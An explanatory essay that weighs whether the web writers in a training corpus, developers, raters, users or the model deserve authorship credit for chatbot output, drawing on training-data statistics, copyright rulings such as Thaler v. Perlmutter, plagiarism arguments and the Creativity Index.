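# Who deserves credit for what language models write: the case for and against the internet as author

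## The claim that the internet wrote it, and how a language model is made

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time calculating which piece is likely to come next. Companies and research institutes build these models from huge collections of existing writing, most of it from the web, and offer them to the public as chatbots such as ChatGPT. Few of the people who wrote this material agreed to its use or were paid for it. Some critics conclude that these people really wrote whatever the models produce, and that AI companies take credit and profits that belong to others.

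The question comes up with even the plainest output. A user asks a chatbot why bread rises and a few seconds later reads something like this:

Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. Kneading links proteins in the flour into gluten, a stretchy mesh that traps the gas, so the dough swells. In the oven the gas expands further, and then the heat sets the loaf.

Credit for the chatbot's paragraph about yeast could go to several parties. Bakers, food chemists and people on cooking forums have explained yeast many thousands of times, and the model learned from many of those explanations. The developer selected the text, paid for the computing and decided what kind of answer the chatbot should give. Workers paid by the developer wrote sample answers and rated the model's drafts, which is probably part of why the paragraph is short and calm. The user supplied the question.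 The model could also get credit because, as far as anyone knows, no person had ever put those words in that order.

How strong each of these claims is depends a good deal on what happens between the web page and the paragraph.

### From web pages to a base model

Commercial developers rarely publish what their models learn from, so the clearest accounts come from research groups that release everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of the web in Common Crawl, a public archive. Automatic filters removed spam and adult sites, pages with too little text or too many symbols, repetitive pages, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Two thirds of those were exact copies of others. Removing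 these and near-copies, such as the same article under different sites' headers, left 9.7 billion.

The team then used a classifier to score each page by its resemblance to a set of good examples, which included plain-language answers from a Reddit forum and logs of people talking to earlier chatbots. They removed low-scoring pages and included some of the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those in the archive.

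The resulting training corpus, the text the model learns from, holds 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Pages from Common Crawl make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. So "the internet" is a loose name for the author. Much of the removed text was junk or duplication, but everyone who wrote in Spanish or Hindi was removed too, and the remaining writers are an unrepresentative sample of humanity. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that the corpus for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29.

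In pretraining, the stage that takes most of the computing, the model learns to predict the next token of this text. At each position in a document, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. After "yeast feeds on", a half-trained model might give "sugars" a probability of 0.01. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "sugars", the penalty is 4.6. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Later in training, the same word might get a probability of 0.5 and a penalty of only 0.7. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments give the model its grammar, most of its factual knowledge, and a detailed statistical picture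 of how explanations of bread usually go.

Training produces a set of parameters, with no separate copy of the corpus. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describe six fully open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). One of the smaller ones learned from about 22 trillion tokens and fits in 18 gigabytes, which is less than one byte for every thousand tokens. That is too small to hold an archive of the corpus, but it can hold particular passages. Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that users could get a large model to output specific information from its training data. Researchers have to measure how often ordinary outputs repeat their sources.

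### From base model to chatbot

A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, continues documents. Given a question about bread, it may well continue with four more questions, as a web page listing common questions would. Post-training turns it into something that answers. Developers show the model sample answers, some written by paid workers and a growing number by other models. They also collect ratings of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers use people's preferences between answers to build a second model, the reward model, and then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Tens of thousands of people do this rating work, according to *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025).

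Some tasks need no rater because a program can check the result, such as whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version in which the reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, and training aims to raise the average reward. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with its reasoning, and a program checks the final answers. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the reasoning in the successful attempts more probable. The K2 Team applied the idea beyond mathematics, to tasks in which their models searched for information, used software tools or dealt with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome.

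This stage is hard to reconcile with the claim that the internet wrote the output. In pretraining the model learns to predict the next token of an existing document, but here it learns from its own successful attempts, which the program selects for being correct, whether or not they resemble anything a person wrote. People still supplied the problem and the answer key and, through pretraining, the model's ability to make a sensible attempt at all.

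Researchers disagree about how much the reinforcement learning stage adds. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) says it is still open whether the stage teaches new abilities, and cites evidence that base models already backtrack and check their work. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to expect limits. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward is 0 and there is nothing to reinforce, so the standard method may stay within what the base model could already sometimes do. The paper proposes that a suitable curriculum can take a model past that boundary. The boundary matters less for authorship than it might seem, because a base model that would reach a solution once in a thousand tries need not have read that solution anywhere.

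### Parrots, photocopies and collaborations

The replay claim is that a model's output is existing human writing, repeated or recombined. Its best-known slogan is "stochastic parrot", Bender and colleagues' term for a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argue, roughly, that language pairs forms with meanings, and a corpus contains only the forms. People speak to get something across to a listener, with some idea of what the listener already knows. The model has no such purpose, so on their view the reader supplies whatever sense the bread paragraph makes.

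That argument is about meaning, not about whether the people in the corpus deserve credit or pay. If anything, it counts against the idea that they do. Bender and her co-authors worried that synthetic text enters conversations with nobody accountable for it, and if nobody is accountable for a text, it is hard to say that ten thousand bakers wrote it.

Its factual half has also been tested directly. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the strong version of the hypothesis, which holds that surface patterns (this word tends to follow that one) explain everything a model does. They described invented languages with rare or unheard-of features to several models and gave no sample sentences, so that familiar patterns would often favour the wrong output. They collected 50 outputs for each rule from each of five set-ups. The models' outputs shifted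 in the direction the instructions called for, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, though performance varied a lot and the one base model showed weaker effects. Zimmerman and her co-authors conclude that the strong hypothesis is false, but say they have not shown human-like understanding. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) reaches a related view of models that write out their reasoning, because these models, unlike parrots, gain information from text they have just produced. Neither result makes a model independent of its corpus, because the models learned from human writing how to respond to the words in the instructions.

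A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail, which software replaces with estimates when someone opens the file. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) suggested that ChatGPT does the same to the web's text. It produces approximations of that text, whereas a search engine returns quotations, and the lost detail is hard to notice because the approximations are grammatical. In this comparison, false statements result from the software filling the gaps. In Chiang's view, paraphrasing also makes the program seem more impressive than quoting word for word would, because it then resembles a student who has understood the material.

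Chiang's main evidence was arithmetic. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, could nearly always add two-digit numbers but got only about 10% of five-digit sums right, and apparently never learned to carry the 1. Chiang granted that most of its correct sums appear nowhere on the web, so even in 2023 his analogy allowed that the model did more than look up answers. His evidence is now out of date, since the largest *K2-Horizon* model scored 92.5% on the 2026 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, before any post-training.

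Chiang also said he would give up the analogy if models could produce text as good as the text they learned from, good enough to train new models on. He expected OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output out of the next model's training data, since resaving a JPEG only makes it worse. Developers now train models on synthetic text deliberately. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the main K2-Horizon corpus are synthetic, including worked solutions to some 250 million maths problems. The K2 Team did not check most of this material for correctness, reasoning that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of useful tokens. The team did give web text the largest share of the mix, because it predicted that larger models would gain most from it. Still, by Chiang's own test the analogy has lost most of its force. The synthetic text also depends on human writing, since the models that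 wrote it learned from human writing, and about 3 trillion tokens of it draw on web documents that the K2 Team retrieved for the purpose. The debt to human writers is now partly indirect, which makes it harder to trace.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft and a pioneer of virtual reality, also thinks that the output comes from people, and he is pleased about it. Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 lecture he called AI "a collaboration of humans" and compared naming the contributors to citation in science, saying "We don't erase each other." *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) reports that he compared AI to Wikipedia, except that people contributed to the models far less voluntarily and are far less visible. He objects to the culture and economics around the technology. In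 USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he wrote that the model itself "simply finds hidden correspondences in what people did", and he called that description high praise.

Lanier proposes "data dignity," the idea that the people behind the data should be acknowledged, and perhaps paid, for what a model makes from it. In a Berkeley talk, UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), he proposed a calculation to estimate the relative influence of specific inputs on a result. At first it might cover only the few people who mattered unusually to a given output, leaving out the billions who helped teach the model grammar. That could work for a story requested in the manner of a living novelist, but it suits the bread paragraph poorly, since probably nobody mattered unusually to it. The scheme depends on being able to trace an output to the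 documents behind it.

Lanier concedes that thinking of AI as a creature and thinking of it as a collaboration are equivalent "from a strict technical point of view". If so, no experiment could establish or refute the collaboration view. It is a recommendation about how to treat people. There may be good reasons to adopt it, but it won't help an editor determine whether a particular writer contributed to a particular paragraph.

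Farrell and colleagues, who come from political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, is useful because it reduces what many buyers and sellers know and want to one number, losing nearly all the detail. Farrell and colleagues borrow Chiang's JPEG comparison but not his scorn, because they think such technologies work by losing detail. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

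The cover letter example may favour the account, which fits a routine letter much better than a hard maths problem that a model solved after training on its own attempts. The account covers human raters but includes little about rewards for checkable answers. The comparison with markets also doesn't show who should be paid, since nobody pays royalties to the buyers and sellers whose choices set the price of wheat. The four do identify a conflict of interest that recurs with each new technology of this kind, in which distributors profit when they get information cheaply and producers profit when distribution is cheap. The four expect this conflict to be especially sharp here because a few companies own the models, and they treat its outcome as a political matter.

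### Four claims that need different evidence

Bender and Chiang belittle language models, while Lanier and the Farrell group admire them, but a reader of any of these writers could conclude that "people wrote it". In arguments about credit, people use that phrase to make at least four different claims.

- The output copies human writing. This is the replay claim, and the evidence for it would be a comparison of the output with the training corpus, or at least with the web, for shared runs of words. The comparison needs a baseline, because people reuse stock phrases too.
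- The output could not exist without that writing. For the corpus as a whole this is hardly in dispute, since with no text there is nothing to pretrain on. For a single writer it means showing that the output would have come out differently if that writer's pages had been missing. With billions of documents in the corpus, that is a lot to show.
- The writers are its authors. No measurement can settle this alone. It takes a standard for authorship first, and then facts about who met it: who chose the words, for instance, and who will answer for them.
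- Someone owes the writers money or ownership. Here the relevant facts are what the writers agreed to, what the law required of the developer, who gained or lost, and by how much. Senator Bernie Sanders has taken a version of this claim into US politics.

None of these follows from another without further argument. Dependence is the easiest to establish and the one from which people infer too much. Every chemist depended on teachers, but journals do not list those teachers as authors. Matching text does not even prove that the model needed the page it matches, because the match can be a coincidence, as it often is with a sentence as common as "yeast feeds on sugars". Authorship and payment do not always go together either. Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, but a publisher who prints it tomorrow owes his descendants nothing, while the workers who rated the chatbot's answers earned wages and will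 not be credited as authors.

Refuting one claim does not refute the others. A developer who shows that the bread paragraph matches no page in the corpus has refuted only the replay claim. The developer may still have copied cookbooks it had no right to copy, and if so, may owe their authors money even if the chatbot never repeats a line from them.

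## Deciding what makes someone an author

Whether the bread paragraph's authors include the writers in the training corpus depends on the test for authorship, and people who decide such questions use different tests. Critics usually look for whoever chose the words. Many philosophers add that an author must have meant to write something of the kind. Scientific journals require authors to answer for errors, and US copyright law requires a human creator. The choice of test matters a lot for a chatbot's output, but hardly at all for most books, where one person passes all four.

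### Choosing the words and meaning them

Nobody whose writing is in the corpus chose the words of the bread paragraph. Someone on a baking forum chose the words of her own post, and if one of her sentences appears in the paragraph, she is the author of that sentence. The developer decided that answers should be short and calm, but not what they should say about gluten. The user chose the subject. The model's calculation of probabilities, together with the random draw that chatbots commonly use to pick each token, produced "a stretchy mesh" rather than "an elastic net".

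The model chose the words if choosing only requires the power to make a text come out one way rather than another. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, define control in this sense, without requiring intention. They add that the less control a user has over an output, the more the system has. Most people mean more than this by choosing, such as rejecting a word for a reason.

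Even a person who chooses every word doesn't always get the main credit. *On the Question of Authorship in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Soos and Haroutunian, 2023) points out that library cataloguers list a Hebrew edition of *Wuthering Heights* under Emily Brontë, although the translator chose every Hebrew word. A defender of the corpus might compare a model to a translator, but the comparison is weak because a translator carries over one particular story, and no particular work survives in the bread paragraph. Another of the paper's examples, the song "It's All Coming Back to Me Now", is a better comparison. The novel may have inspired Jim Steinman to write it, and people still treat it as a separate work.

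Intention doesn't support the corpus's claim to authorship either. The user meant to get an explanation of bread, though not this one in particular. The developer meant to build something that answers questions, and the person on the forum meant to help someone whose loaf was flat. US copyright law defines a joint work as one that its authors prepared "with the intention that their contributions be merged" into a single whole. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit cited this definition as one sign that authors must be human, since machines "do not intend anything". The definition also excludes the people whose writing is in the corpus, because they had no idea that anyone would merge their posts into anything.

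A user can supply the missing intention afterwards. If she reads the paragraph, agrees with it and prints it in her bakery's leaflet, she means what it tells her customers, much as a president means a speech that a staff member wrote.

### Answering for mistakes

The journals' test comes from a rule of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which Miller quotes in *Holding Large Language Models to Account*. Authors must have taken part in the work closely enough to "take public responsibility for the content". They must be able to defend the evidence and the conclusions, and willing to admit errors in public. Two bodies that advise journals, the Committee on Publication Ethics and the World Association of Medical Editors, called for a ban on AI authors because AI programs cannot take responsibility. *Nature* agreed, and asks researchers to disclose their use of a model in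 the methods section instead.

Miller, a philosopher in Geneva, thinks that any model good enough to contribute to science would qualify. He argues that a model that makes a real contribution must be using language, because text is all it produces. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that using language means following rules, and that anything that follows rules can break them systematically. Models do this when they fluently state falsehoods, and further training makes such errors rarer. For Miller, the kind of responsibility that matters to science is the ability to improve after failures. He also notes that chatbots already defend their answers and apologise for mistakes.

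The argument shows that a model can be wrong and that someone can correct it, but not that the model can answer for its errors. A chatbot that apologises to a user won't later write to the journal to withdraw the claim, and the developer does the retraining. Miller also reports a more difficult objection from the philosophers Jenkins and Lin, that journals credit authors who have died and can no longer answer for anything. But a dead author usually accepted responsibility for the work while alive. The rule makes sense if it requires only that somebody did so, even if that person is no longer available.

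On that reading, the writers in the corpus have no better claim to authorship than the model. They have never seen the bread paragraph. If it contained the false claim that yeast feeds on salt, nobody on the baking forum would have a duty to correct it. The developer would have some duty to fix a chatbot that often made such errors, and a user who printed the mistake in a leaflet would be responsible for the leaflet.

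The academic writing blog Inframethodology takes the stricter view that a model that cannot take responsibility for mistakes should not be credited, cited or acknowledged, just as a word processor isn't. Withholding credit is reasonable, but banning acknowledgement is not, because scientists routinely name their instruments so that readers can judge the results, without treating those instruments as co-authors.

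### The human creator in copyright law

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture with the US Copyright Office, naming his program, the Creativity Machine, as the only author and himself as the owner. The Office refused, and in March 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. The Copyright Act never defines "author", so the judges looked at its provisions about authors. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, certain rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and a transfer needs a signature. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. The judges did not treat any one of these features as essential, noting that married women in the nineteenth century wrote protected books although the law barred them from owning the copyright.

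Thaler replied that companies count as authors of what their employees write, so he could count as the author of what his machine made. The judges answered that the Act lets an employer be "considered the author" only of something a human first created. By the same reasoning, a developer could not claim the bread paragraph as its own work unless an employee had written it. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

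The case left open how much a person has to do, because Thaler had told the Office that the machine worked on its own and argued too late that he was the author himself. Two months before the appeal ruling, the U.S. Copyright Office had concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which drew on more than 10,000 public comments, that copyright protects whatever a person expresses in a work, even if the rest comes from AI. It does not protect material over which no human had enough control, and with current technology a prompt alone does not give enough control. According to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), a user can still qualify by creatively arranging or changing the output, or by adding her own work that remains visible in the result.

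The reasoning about prompts rests on an old distinction in copyright law, which protects the way someone expresses an idea but leaves the idea free for everyone. *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the Office's view that prompts are instructions that "convey unprotectible ideas". The Office also considered users who add detail, give some terms more weight, or try repeatedly. It found that the systems still added things users hadn't asked for and left out things they had requested, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*.

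A pending case tests how far that goes. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to refine a picture in the image generator Midjourney, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, and the picture won first prize at the Colorado State Fair. The Office refused to register it, and Allen sued in 2024. Government lawyers argue in the U.S. Copyright Office's *US reply brief and cross motion for summary judgment* (2026) that Allen picked a favourite from the images the program generated, that this machine-made image cannot be copyrighted, and that he then revised it only modestly in Photoshop. Allen's side can compare his work to photography, since photographers also take hundreds of frames and keep one, and the law has protected photographs since the nineteenth century. The government can answer that a photographer decides where to stand and when to press the button. The law firm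 McBrayer expected a ruling by the third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, when Faegre Drinker published *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement* (2026), so anyone relying on the Office's view of prompts may want to check whether the court has accepted it.

If six hundred attempts to steer one picture do not make Allen its author, it is hard to see how posting a photograph online years earlier could make anyone its author. If a person could become an author just by having written part of the corpus, every chatbot paragraph would have millions of human authors, and the "purely AI-generated" material that the Office excludes from protection would not exist. Under current US practice, the bread paragraph most likely has no author, which seems strange only if we assume that every text must have one.

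### Measuring what the user added

Outside copyright disputes, an editor may care more about where the ideas came from than about the wording. In *Value Over Language Model*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) describe a peer reviewer who finds four specific flaws in a paper and asks a chatbot to turn her notes into a full review. AI-text detectors would flag the review, even though she did the important part by finding the flaws.

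Their method estimates how much of a document's content a model would not have produced without help. The model first writes a comparison document from the bare task, such as a headline. A program then breaks both documents into short lists of facts, and the model rewrites each document from its list, which keeps a person's writing style from affecting the result. Each rewritten document's score is the average of log *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives a token given only the task and the text so far. A document full of information that is improbable under the model scores lower than the comparison document. The program then deletes facts, starting in the main version with the most improbable ones, until a statistical test no longer shows that the document scores lower than the comparison. If a document yields *K* facts and *i* are left at the end, its value is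 1 − *i*/*K*. An article that starts with 20 facts and ends with 6 gets 0.7.

On 100 newspaper articles, with the headline as the task, the median score was 0.7 for articles by people and 0 for articles by the model. When the researchers had the model translate the human articles into Korean or German and back, the scores stayed close to those of the originals, even though the model had written every sentence of the translations. Articles from a different model scored somewhat above zero although no person was involved, partly because traces of style affected the scores.

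A reporter's facts raise the measure's value however the model words them, but copyright protects wording, not facts. The peer reviewer might therefore own very little of her review even though it would score high. School essays scored lower than news articles, presumably because students use few little-known facts, but the students still wrote them, so a low value doesn't show that a machine or the corpus wrote the text. When the whole conversation with the chatbot is available, reading it is probably the better way to find out who contributed what.

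### Ballads, Wikipedia and collective creation

The best case for the corpus as author relies on texts written by many people. "Scarborough Fair" took its present form as singers learned it from one another, forgot some verses and made up others. A long Wikipedia article may have thousands of editors, most of them anonymous, and it seems natural to say that they wrote it together. If so, a text can have a great many authors, most of whom may be unknown and may have contributed very little. The small size of each person's contribution to the corpus is therefore no objection to counting the corpus as an author.

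Khosrowi and colleagues develop this thought into a framework called collective-centered creation. They argue that it is misleading to ask for *the* creator of an AI output, because users, developers, writers and artists in the training data, and the model itself may all have contributed. Credit should depend on the nature and importance of each contribution. To judge importance, they ask what the output would have looked like without that contribution. In one of their examples, Jake hands a painter brushes she would otherwise have fetched herself, while Jerome changes the painting by suggesting the composition and discussing the textures. They also ask how precisely a contributor could steer the result, and whether the contribution was new and particular to that person.

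These questions distinguish between contributors whom the phrase "the internet wrote it" groups together. An illustrator whose style a user requests by name may do well on all of them except control, and Khosrowi and colleagues think that people like her can have strong claims to be co-creators. The forum baker does badly because thousands of others explained gluten too, so the paragraph would have come out much the same without her. Developers usually don't count as co-creators of a particular output, though they are responsible for a system's general tendencies.

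The framework is less helpful for the corpus as a whole. The strongest argument for crediting the corpus is that there would be no output without it. But when Khosrowi and colleagues discuss individual users, they set aside whether the output would otherwise exist and ask who shaped it, given that it does. The corpus did shape the paragraph, but it isn't anyone who could receive the credit, and dividing the credit among the writers returns us to the case of the baker. In the framework, "creator" is also broader than "author" and covers any person or thing that contributes significantly, including a model, so a reader can accept the framework and still deny that the writers are authors.

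The comparison with ballads and Wikipedia fails mainly because the people who made those had a project in common. The singers who shaped "Scarborough Fair" knew they were all singing the same song, and Wikipedia's editors work on a page that they can see, and can undo one another's changes. One person in the corpus was reviewing a toaster and another was arguing about gluten on a diet forum, and there was no text that both were trying to make. The fact that the writers in the corpus approved no output doesn't set them apart from the ballad singers, since most of those singers never heard the version that ended up on records.

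The problem with treating the internet as the author is clearest when the output does harm. Suppose a chatbot falsely states that a named baker poisoned her customers. The model learned how such accusations are worded from thousands of crime reports. None of the reporters who wrote them would accept a share of the blame, and it would be absurd to ask them to. But a Wikipedia editor who had added the same sentence to an article would be responsible for it.

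### Credit for good output and blame for bad

A defender of the corpus can reply that credit and blame need not go together. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in 2023 that for users of language models they often don't. Suppose a user types one line and gets an excellent essay about bread. People earn credit for an achievement through skill, effort or sacrifice, and she supplied hardly any of these. But if the essay contains dangerous advice and she publishes it without reading it, her carelessness is enough to make her blameworthy, and she has less excuse for not checking because she saved hours on writing. So for the same small effort, she may deserve little credit if the essay is good and full blame if it is harmful. The argument is weaker for someone who spends days on a text with a model's help and contributes ideas of her own.

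The asymmetry is reversed for the writers in the corpus. They put in skill and effort, but they deserve no blame for the output because they neither knew of it nor could have prevented it. Someone who posts falsehoods so that models will learn them is an exception, because that person intends the harm. The other writers are like teachers, whom people thank for a pupil's success but don't hold responsible for the pupil's crimes. They deserve thanks, and perhaps public acknowledgement, but this doesn't make them authors, because authors must answer for what they write as well as take credit for it.

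A good paragraph can exist without anyone deserving credit for it, even if many people deserve credit for other work that led to it. So if the user deserves little credit and the model can't deserve any, it doesn't follow that the rest belongs to the corpus.

Surveys suggest that people hold models to a different standard from colleagues. He et al. (2025) asked knowledge workers how to share credit between a person and an AI partner for different kinds and amounts of contribution. According to Sharma et al., people consistently gave the AI less credit than a human partner who had contributed the same. That could be prejudice, or a sensible view that credit should go to someone who can also take the blame. The survey was about sharing credit with a machine, so it gives no direct evidence of what people think the writers whose text trained the machine deserve. Intuitions are also an unreliable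 guide here. Khosrowi et al. cite research in which people assigned credit on questionable grounds, such as how human a system seemed.

### Humans recycle language too

Defenders of AI companies often answer the whole complaint by pointing out, with plenty of support, that people borrow their language too. O'Connor (2023), in *A linguistic anthropologist explains how humans are like ChatGPT*, follows the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who held that people's words come to them already marked by the contexts in which others used them. The novelist Italo Calvino went further in a 1967 lecture that McCray describes in *What Is Authorship When Machines Can Write*. He called writing a "combinatorial game" and thought that an author at her best works like a writing machine.

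The reply defeats one argument, that a model's dependence on the corpus is enough to make the corpus an author. If depending on earlier writers transferred authorship to them, Brontë would not be the author of *Wuthering Heights*, because she built it partly out of things she had read. Authorship of the baking forum posts would pass to the cookbook writers the posters learned from, and authorship of the cookbooks would pass to whoever taught those writers to bake. It would keep moving back and never settle on anybody.

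It doesn't follow that a model is an author in the way Brontë was. She also chose her words for reasons, meant to write a novel and could answer for it. Noam Chomsky stresses how unlike human speakers chatbots are, and O'Connor thinks that both he and Bakhtin are right. O'Connor also observes that the speaker may not be the person responsible for the words, as when a president reads out somebody else's speech.

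The most obvious difference between a model's borrowing and a person's is scale. Someone who read for two hours a day over sixty years, at 300 words a minute, would read about 800 million words. The *Olmo 3* corpus has several thousand times as many. But scale weakens individual claims to authorship, because it makes each writer's part in any one output smaller. It may still matter financially, because a novelist who has learned from other novels can't produce competing books by the million.

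Commercial use doesn't change who wrote a text either. Brontë was still the author of her novel when her publisher sold it. Profit is relevant to what a developer owes and whether it could legally copy the text. Failing to acknowledge a source can wrong the person who should have been named, but it doesn't make her the author of something she didn't write. People also acknowledge fewer of their influences than they like to think. Martin (2026), in *Automated plagiarism*, cites research on scientific papers whose references listed only a small fraction of what had influenced them.

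### Plagiarism without authorship

Martin, a social scientist at the University of Wollongong in Australia, nevertheless thinks that models plagiarise. Plagiarism usually means presenting other people's words or ideas as one's own without suitable acknowledgement. Martin notes that everyone condemns a student who copies an essay, but hardly anyone minds when a politician takes credit for a speechwriter's work. He thinks language models introduce a new variety, "automated plagiarism". They can usually avoid repeating a source word for word, but they mix ideas from many people and leave out the names. When they do give references, they tend to take them from other people's literature reviews. Martin thinks it is useful to call a model a plagiarist even though it has no intent to deceive, because its output does what a human plagiarist's does.

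This charge can hold even if the writers aren't authors of the output, because they are still authors of their own work. It requires only that somebody used that work without the customary acknowledgement. If a chatbot gives a researcher an unusual hypothesis that comes from one little-known paper, and she publishes it as her own, that paper's author has a complaint against her. The complaint would be just as strong if she had got the idea from a colleague who forgot to mention its source. The developer may share the fault if its product could have shown the source and didn't.

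But the charge of plagiarism holds only where someone ought to have named a source, and Martin applies it more widely when he calls model output in general "systematic plagiarism of ideas". He himself says that nobody writing about evolution has to cite Darwin for ideas that everyone knows. How yeast makes bread rise is also common knowledge, and a baker who wrote the paragraph herself would cite nobody. Martin also writes that models hold complete texts in databases, but a model keeps only some passages word for word, and those are the clearest candidates for the charge.

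Martin suggests dealing with this by separating settings where credit matters, such as scientific papers, from settings where it doesn't, and letting AI operate freely in the latter. His example of the latter is the summary Google shows above its search results, whose readers mostly don't care who wrote the sources. But the people who wrote them may care a good deal, since Martin himself reports that such summaries sharply reduce visits to the original sites, and some sites depend on those visits.

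## Testing whether an output copies its sources

Copying is easier to check than plagiarism, because nobody has to decide who deserved credit. Some researchers search the web for phrases from a model's ordinary output, while others measure how much of a known book the model can reproduce. The second kind of result doesn't show that ordinary output is copied, since a model that can reproduce *Harry Potter* may still write a paragraph about yeast that exists nowhere else.

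### Searching the web for an output's phrases

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) proposed the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text someone could assemble from phrases already on the web. They suspected that much of the creativity people see in language models belongs to those who wrote the web's text, which is close to the replay claim. They compared a skilled author to a composer and a model to a DJ who blends other people's tracks.

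The index relies on n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words. Choose a minimum length *L*, say five words. A word in the text counts as unique at that length if it belongs to no run of five or more words that also appears in the reference corpus, a large collection of web pages. The text's *L*-uniqueness is the share of its words that are unique in this sense:

uniq(*x*, *L*) = (words of *x* outside every matching run of *L* or more words) ÷ (all words of *x*)

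The Creativity Index is the sum of these shares for every *L* from 5 to 12. A text of twelve or more words that appears in the corpus in full scores 0, and a text that shares no five-word run with the corpus scores 8.

The first sentence of the bread paragraph has twelve words: "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide." Suppose one page in the corpus contains "yeast feeds on sugars in the dough" and another contains "and gives off carbon dioxide". Suppose also that no other run of five or more words from the sentence appears anywhere in the corpus, apart from pieces of the seven-word phrase.

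| Minimum length *L* | Matches long enough to count | Words outside them | *L*-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | both phrases | 0 of 12 | 0 |
| 6 | the seven-word phrase | 5 of 12 | 0.42 |
| 7 | the seven-word phrase | 5 of 12 | 0.42 |
| 8 to 12 | none | 12 of 12 | 1 at each of five lengths |

The sum is 5.83 out of a possible 8, which is fairly high for a sentence in which every word comes from a phrase somebody had already written. The index mostly reflects the length of the borrowed pieces. If the whole sentence had appeared on one page in the corpus, the score would have been 0.

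A text contains many runs of words that could match the corpus. Even a 12-word sentence has 36 runs of five or more words. Lu and colleagues' search program, DJ Search, avoids checking most of them. It can skip the shorter pieces of any phrase it finds, because they must be in the corpus too, and any longer phrase that contains a missing one.

The program begins with "yeast feeds on sugars in" and adds one word at a time until the phrase no longer appears in the corpus, which happens when it adds "and". It then drops "yeast" from the front and checks again. Once the phrase has shrunk to five words, the program moves it along the sentence until it reaches "and gives off carbon dioxide". This takes 11 checks. A text never needs more than twice as many checks as it has words, so a 256-word passage needs at most 512, whereas checking every run separately would take almost 32,000.

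The program can also accept close paraphrases. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. To compare two phrases, it pairs each word that carries meaning with the most similar word in the other phrase and averages the differences. A page containing "yeast consumes the sugars in dough" might then count as a match for part of the sentence.

### Professional writers and older models

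For the main experiment, Lu and colleagues took 100 excerpts from recent novels, 100 modern poems and 100 famous speeches. They gave each model the opening sentence or line of a human text and asked it to continue with several paragraphs of a novel, a poem or a speech. The reference corpus was RedPajama, which contains 900 million web documents according to the paper's main text and 100 billion according to an appendix. Many of the poems and speeches were online and would have scored zero, so the researchers first removed pages that copied, quoted or cited them.

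When only exact matches counted, the human texts scored 52.2% higher than the models' for novels, 31.1% higher for poems and 115.3% higher for speeches. The average is 66.2%, the number people usually quote, but without speeches it would be about 42%. The novels give the cleanest comparison, because they came out after the corpus was complete and the researchers had no pages to remove. When close paraphrases counted too, the gap for novels grew to 102.5%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and original made no significant difference.

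The models' matches also came from fewer documents. The researchers needed about 41 web documents to cover half the words of a human novelist's passage with matching phrases, exact or paraphrased, and 13 for a model's. This fits the replay claim better than the overall score does, because it means some existing pages resembled the model's text fairly closely. But Lu and colleagues caution that an overlap does not prove a model memorised a particular document, since the same phrase may occur in many.

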